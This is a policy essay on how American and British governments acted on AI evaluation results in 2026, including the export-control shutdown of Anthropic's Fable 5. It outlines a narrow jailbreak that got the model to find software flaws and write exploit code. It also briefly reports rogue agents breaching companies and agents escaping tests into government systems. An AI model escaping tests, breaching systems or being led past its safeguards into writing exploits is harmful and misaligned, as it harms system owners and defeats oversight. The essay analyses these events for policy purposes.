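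Rivalry between officials seems to explain more of the choice of the NSA. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who both wanted security concerns to count for more in testing. CAISI already tested models for hacking ability, and some officials complained that the order gave CAISI's work to a new group. The order doesn't name CAISI and only requires the three bodies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent.

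### Why CAISI stopped publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. In May the White House had made CAISI take down its announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A national security memo from early June named security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats. CAISI continued to test models privately.

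Officials said the halt would last while agencies carried out the order. This is reasonable, since they might have needed time to decide which results to classify. If so, CAISI should have resumed publishing once the agencies had finished the testing framework in August. In November AP reported that CAISI still wasn't publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started asking why.

A long halt to CAISI's publishing is more likely if the cause was rivalry between agencies or a lasting preference for secrecy. A preference for secrecy would have had the same effect even if every agency had been on good terms. Nobody has publicly suggested that CAISI's results were wrong. If officials had worried that particular details would help attackers, they could have removed those details and let CAISI publish the rest, as AISI does.

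OpenAI asked for CAISI to have more money and responsibility. It did so partly out of self-interest, because it already had a working relationship with CAISI and couldn't be sure how security agencies would treat its launches. Some legislators also supported CAISI. On 25 June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

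### What the order of 12 June rested on

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

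The government didn't publish its letter, but Bloomberg saw it. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited export laws but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the legal grounds as a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls this use of export law new, because the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software remotely was not an export.

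Anthropic gave its account the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic published a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

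Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took these concerns to senior officials on 11 June, according to media reports collected in *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026). An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its views on the model. If so, officials were already looking for problems, and Amazon reported its concerns in response to their request.

Anthropic then checked whether the researchers could have got the same help from models other than Fable 5. It found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same attack code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. On that evidence, removing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep attackers from getting this particular help.

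This comparison comes from the company with the most to gain from it and covers only what Amazon's researchers happened to ask for. A trick that gets past the filters for a harmless task might also work for a harmful one. Officials had some reason to worry about that, since Anthropic itself said the model behind the filters could find and exploit flaws better than all but the best human experts.

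The administration says it acted reluctantly. Sacks says that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had warned the company of a national security threat before giving it 90 minutes to pull the model. Amodei reportedly argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, so both sides may be describing the same conversations. A dated record of the calls would help settle whether officials raised a national security threat before setting the deadline.

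In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave Congress a different account of the evidence. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done that evaluation, he said this was CAISI's job. He also said that no other departments had reviewed the order, and that the law didn't require them to.

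If Kessler was right, a public evaluator's result was behind the most drastic action any government had taken against an AI model. But Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These accounts could both be true. The government had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, so CAISI may have established that the underlying model was dangerous, and Amazon's report may have persuaded officials that people could get past the safeguards. CAISI could confirm or correct this inference, but it isn't publishing, so the public knows its opinion of the safeguards only from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

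On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing evidence. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports the order was based on, who had prepared them, and whether other models could do the same things. They also asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic and whether they had asked the company to make changes voluntarily. A complete answer would be the most useful document for anyone tracing what led to the order.

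The order has two other possible explanations. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned it. The other explanation is the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". Sacks denied a connection. The order came a day after Jassy's warning, which fits the official account better, but the quarrel could still explain why officials chose such a severe response.

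On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

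Before the launch, AISI, the US government and several private groups had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Officials still issued the order after one demonstration of a narrow jailbreak, although Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some. The testers had measured how hard the safeguards were to get past in general, and no one had agreed with the government beforehand on how serious a jailbreak would have to be for it to act.

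Anthropic has since proposed a scale for this, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Testers would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what attackers can already do with other tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily could someone else find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first. The scale would be more useful to a government if it specified a response for each range of scores and someone other than the developer did the scoring.

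### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody could read

On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic case, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI called it a short-term step and objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

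OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do before the launch, so the immediate evidence again came from the company itself. We don't know from public information whether CAISI's testers contributed. The order against Anthropic probably mattered too, since an official told Axios after it that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, so its case makes it less likely that the government was acting only out of hostility to Anthropic.

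The White House's executive order ruled out compulsory licensing only for the new testing system, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The events of June suggest that this is about right for the two companies concerned, though a weaker developer whose models don't worry the NSA may never notice any compulsion.

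The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was final, but wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The announcement came weeks after rogue agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The June order had already set a deadline of 1 August, so the framework would have existed without the breaches. They may have changed its contents, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

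Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers have seen the framework's rules while open-source developers were largely left out, and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish them. The framework was still secret on 13 October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was unclear by then which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question mattered directly to AISI, which had just lost and regained its early access to American models.

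The table separates the possible causes of each step.

| Step | Public evaluator's result | Company's announcement or report | Real incidents | Rivalry and politics | Competition with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Possible, through AISI's test | Strong: Mythos Preview | July's came too late | Strong on who runs the tests | Possible: the order mentions theft by adversaries |
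| Halt to CAISI's reports, June | No sign of any | Indirect, through the order | No sign of any | Strong | No direct evidence |
| Order against Anthropic, 12 June | Claimed by Kessler, with no published test | Strong: Amazon's report | Suspected Chinese use, unproven | Possible | Part of the legal grounds |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Unknown | Strong: OpenAI's preview | No sign of any | Possible | No direct evidence |
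| Testing framework, 3 August | Unknown | Indirect, through the order | Possible effect on its contents | Possible | Unknown |

"Strong" means only that the timing fits and that officials, documents or press reports point to the cause. Several causes can be strong at once, because a policy may need all of them.

More changes followed in autumn, but the role of test results became no clearer. After six companies signed the voluntary accord in late September, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. AP dates this series of changes from the resignation of a little-known Anthropic engineer who warned about the dangers of AI. The order of events doesn't show that the resignation caused the changes, but if it did matter, one person's warning had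 more visible effect on the President than years of published evaluations.

When members of the force met the companies in December, officials were again responding to something that companies had found. The White House repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

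### Fast action, less openness

In 2026 the American government acted quickly on evidence of dangerous abilities, which evaluators had often worried governments would ignore. A presidential order came about eight weeks after Mythos Preview, and a worldwide shutdown came about a day after Jassy's warning. Legislators could hardly have acted as quickly in either case.

But the US government responded to evidence about hacking by giving more control to the agencies that handle secrets. The NSA director got the power to decide which models count. The public no longer gets CAISI's reports, and CAISI's staff now report informally to the White House. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An agency that focuses mainly on foreign hackers may also pay less attention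 to biological risks, or to models that disobey their developers.

Some arguments for secrecy are good. A company that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of what each model can attack would help criminals choose a model. NSA staff also know which flaws foreign spies are using. These are reasons to hide the test questions and some of the results, but poor reasons to hide how the process works, how long it takes and how a company can appeal.

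CAISI may have gained influence in private while saying less in public. It checked Anthropic's repair in June, and Kessler relied on its authority before Congress. An evaluator that aims to bring about change through private briefings could count that as success. But it is close to failure if the goal is to inform voters, legislators and other researchers, who can't see the results or check how officials used them.

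The industry's complaints were mostly about unpredictability. Anthropic said that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general rule, nearly all new releases would stop. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order and adopt a new way of assessing risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Many people who find and fix software flaws had wanted to use these models for that work. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could shift sales to Chinese rivals.

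Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that companies may show officials less of what their models can do if showing them can lead to a shutdown. In June, Anthropic instead promised the government earlier access, help from its staff with testing, and computing power. But it made those promises while its product was switched off, so they don't show what a company would do freely.

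An evaluator can prepare for a government to overreact as well as to do nothing. When reporting a dangerous ability, the evaluator can say which other models have the same ability, as Anthropic did after the event, and propose a proportionate response.

### A proposal for outside checks

On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed two fixes to the executive order. It argues that nobody outside can catch a mistake, because the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it.

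The first fix would be to use federally funded research centres as assessors. These are private organisations, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that do long-term work for the government. They already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for federal use.

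The second repair would have NIST publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", which are not public at present. A hospital or local bank could then find out whether it qualifies for early access to a model that might help it fix its systems.

Publishing the criteria would take little effort and be hard to object to. The outside assessors would probably catch technical errors. They would be independent of the companies but not of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already employs several of them. An assessor that depends on the department for contracts has some reason not to embarrass it, just as Gujarat's pollution auditors had reason not to embarrass the plants that hired them. The results could also stay classified. Neither change would have affected what happened on 12 June, because the Commerce Department acted under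 export law, outside the system that the Federation wants to improve.

### What Britain did with AISI's results

British ministers treated their evaluator differently. In July, a month after the White House silenced CAISI, the Prime Minister moved AISI into the Cabinet Office. AISI kept publishing, and its publications included a report on attacks by its own agents. When American officials cut off AISI's early access to models in September, British ministers made a political effort to restore it.

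None of this shows that AISI's results changed a policy. The British government may want an institute near the centre of power because it is useful in a crisis or gives the country some standing with American companies. To find AISI's effect, researchers need to identify decisions that would have been different without a particular result.

The National Cyber Security Centre's December advice is the clearest candidate for a government action influenced by an evaluation. Its date, its subject and officials' statements all connect it to AISI's finding that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's most secure simulated network. It is less clear what the advice would have been without AISI, since disconnecting unnecessary systems and fixing flaws quickly are standard recommendations. The finding more likely affected how urgently the centre made them, for instance by asking for repairs within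 hours.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham's warning of 30 November is better documented but has had less effect. AISI's published letter shows that he had its evidence, but he had also talked to the heads of the AI companies, and Amodei published his proposals for an American law on the same day. Someone tracing AISI's influence could compare drafts of the speech from before and after its letter arrived. The visible outcome so far is a new Cabinet committee, and it is not yet clear what it will decide.

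Parliament used evidence about AI differently. The MPs who called for a new regulator in November pointed to agents that had escaped from tests and entered government systems. Those were real incidents, which are easier to explain in a debate than a success rate. The committee also had trouble getting a meeting with AISI's director, which can't have helped AISI's influence.

Ministers rejected compulsory testing in December because they feared that companies would withhold their models from Britain. AISI's dependence on voluntary access therefore limits what its results can lead to. A worrying result is an argument for a law, but ministers believe that passing the law could lead companies to withhold the models AISI would test next.

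The American shutdown of Fable 5 in June may have affected British opinion more than any test did. Al Carns, an MP, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model when they lost access to it. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building its own AI. Both were responding to how easily a foreign government could take the model away, rather than to the work of AISI, which had helped to test its safeguards before release.

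Only the American government stopped a model in 2026. British ministers had a well-funded institute and public evidence, but the leading models belong to American companies, and no British law lets a minister block one. The American government had the power to act and published little of its evidence. Two countries are too few to show whether openness makes forceful action less likely, and the difference in power is enough to explain what happened.

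The British government doesn't appear to have published an assessment of AISI's effect on policy. It reports the number of models tested and staff hired, which measure AISI's work rather than its effect. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, could choose twenty AISI reports at random, find out which officials received each one, and look for a decision that changed. Its American equivalent, the Government Accountability Office, could do the same for CAISI, and its auditors can get clearance to read secret papers. Either office could publish the number of decisions that changed without revealing the reports' contents.

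Departments could make the auditors' job much easier by writing down their plans before they see an evaluation result, as a company could with its plans for a launch.
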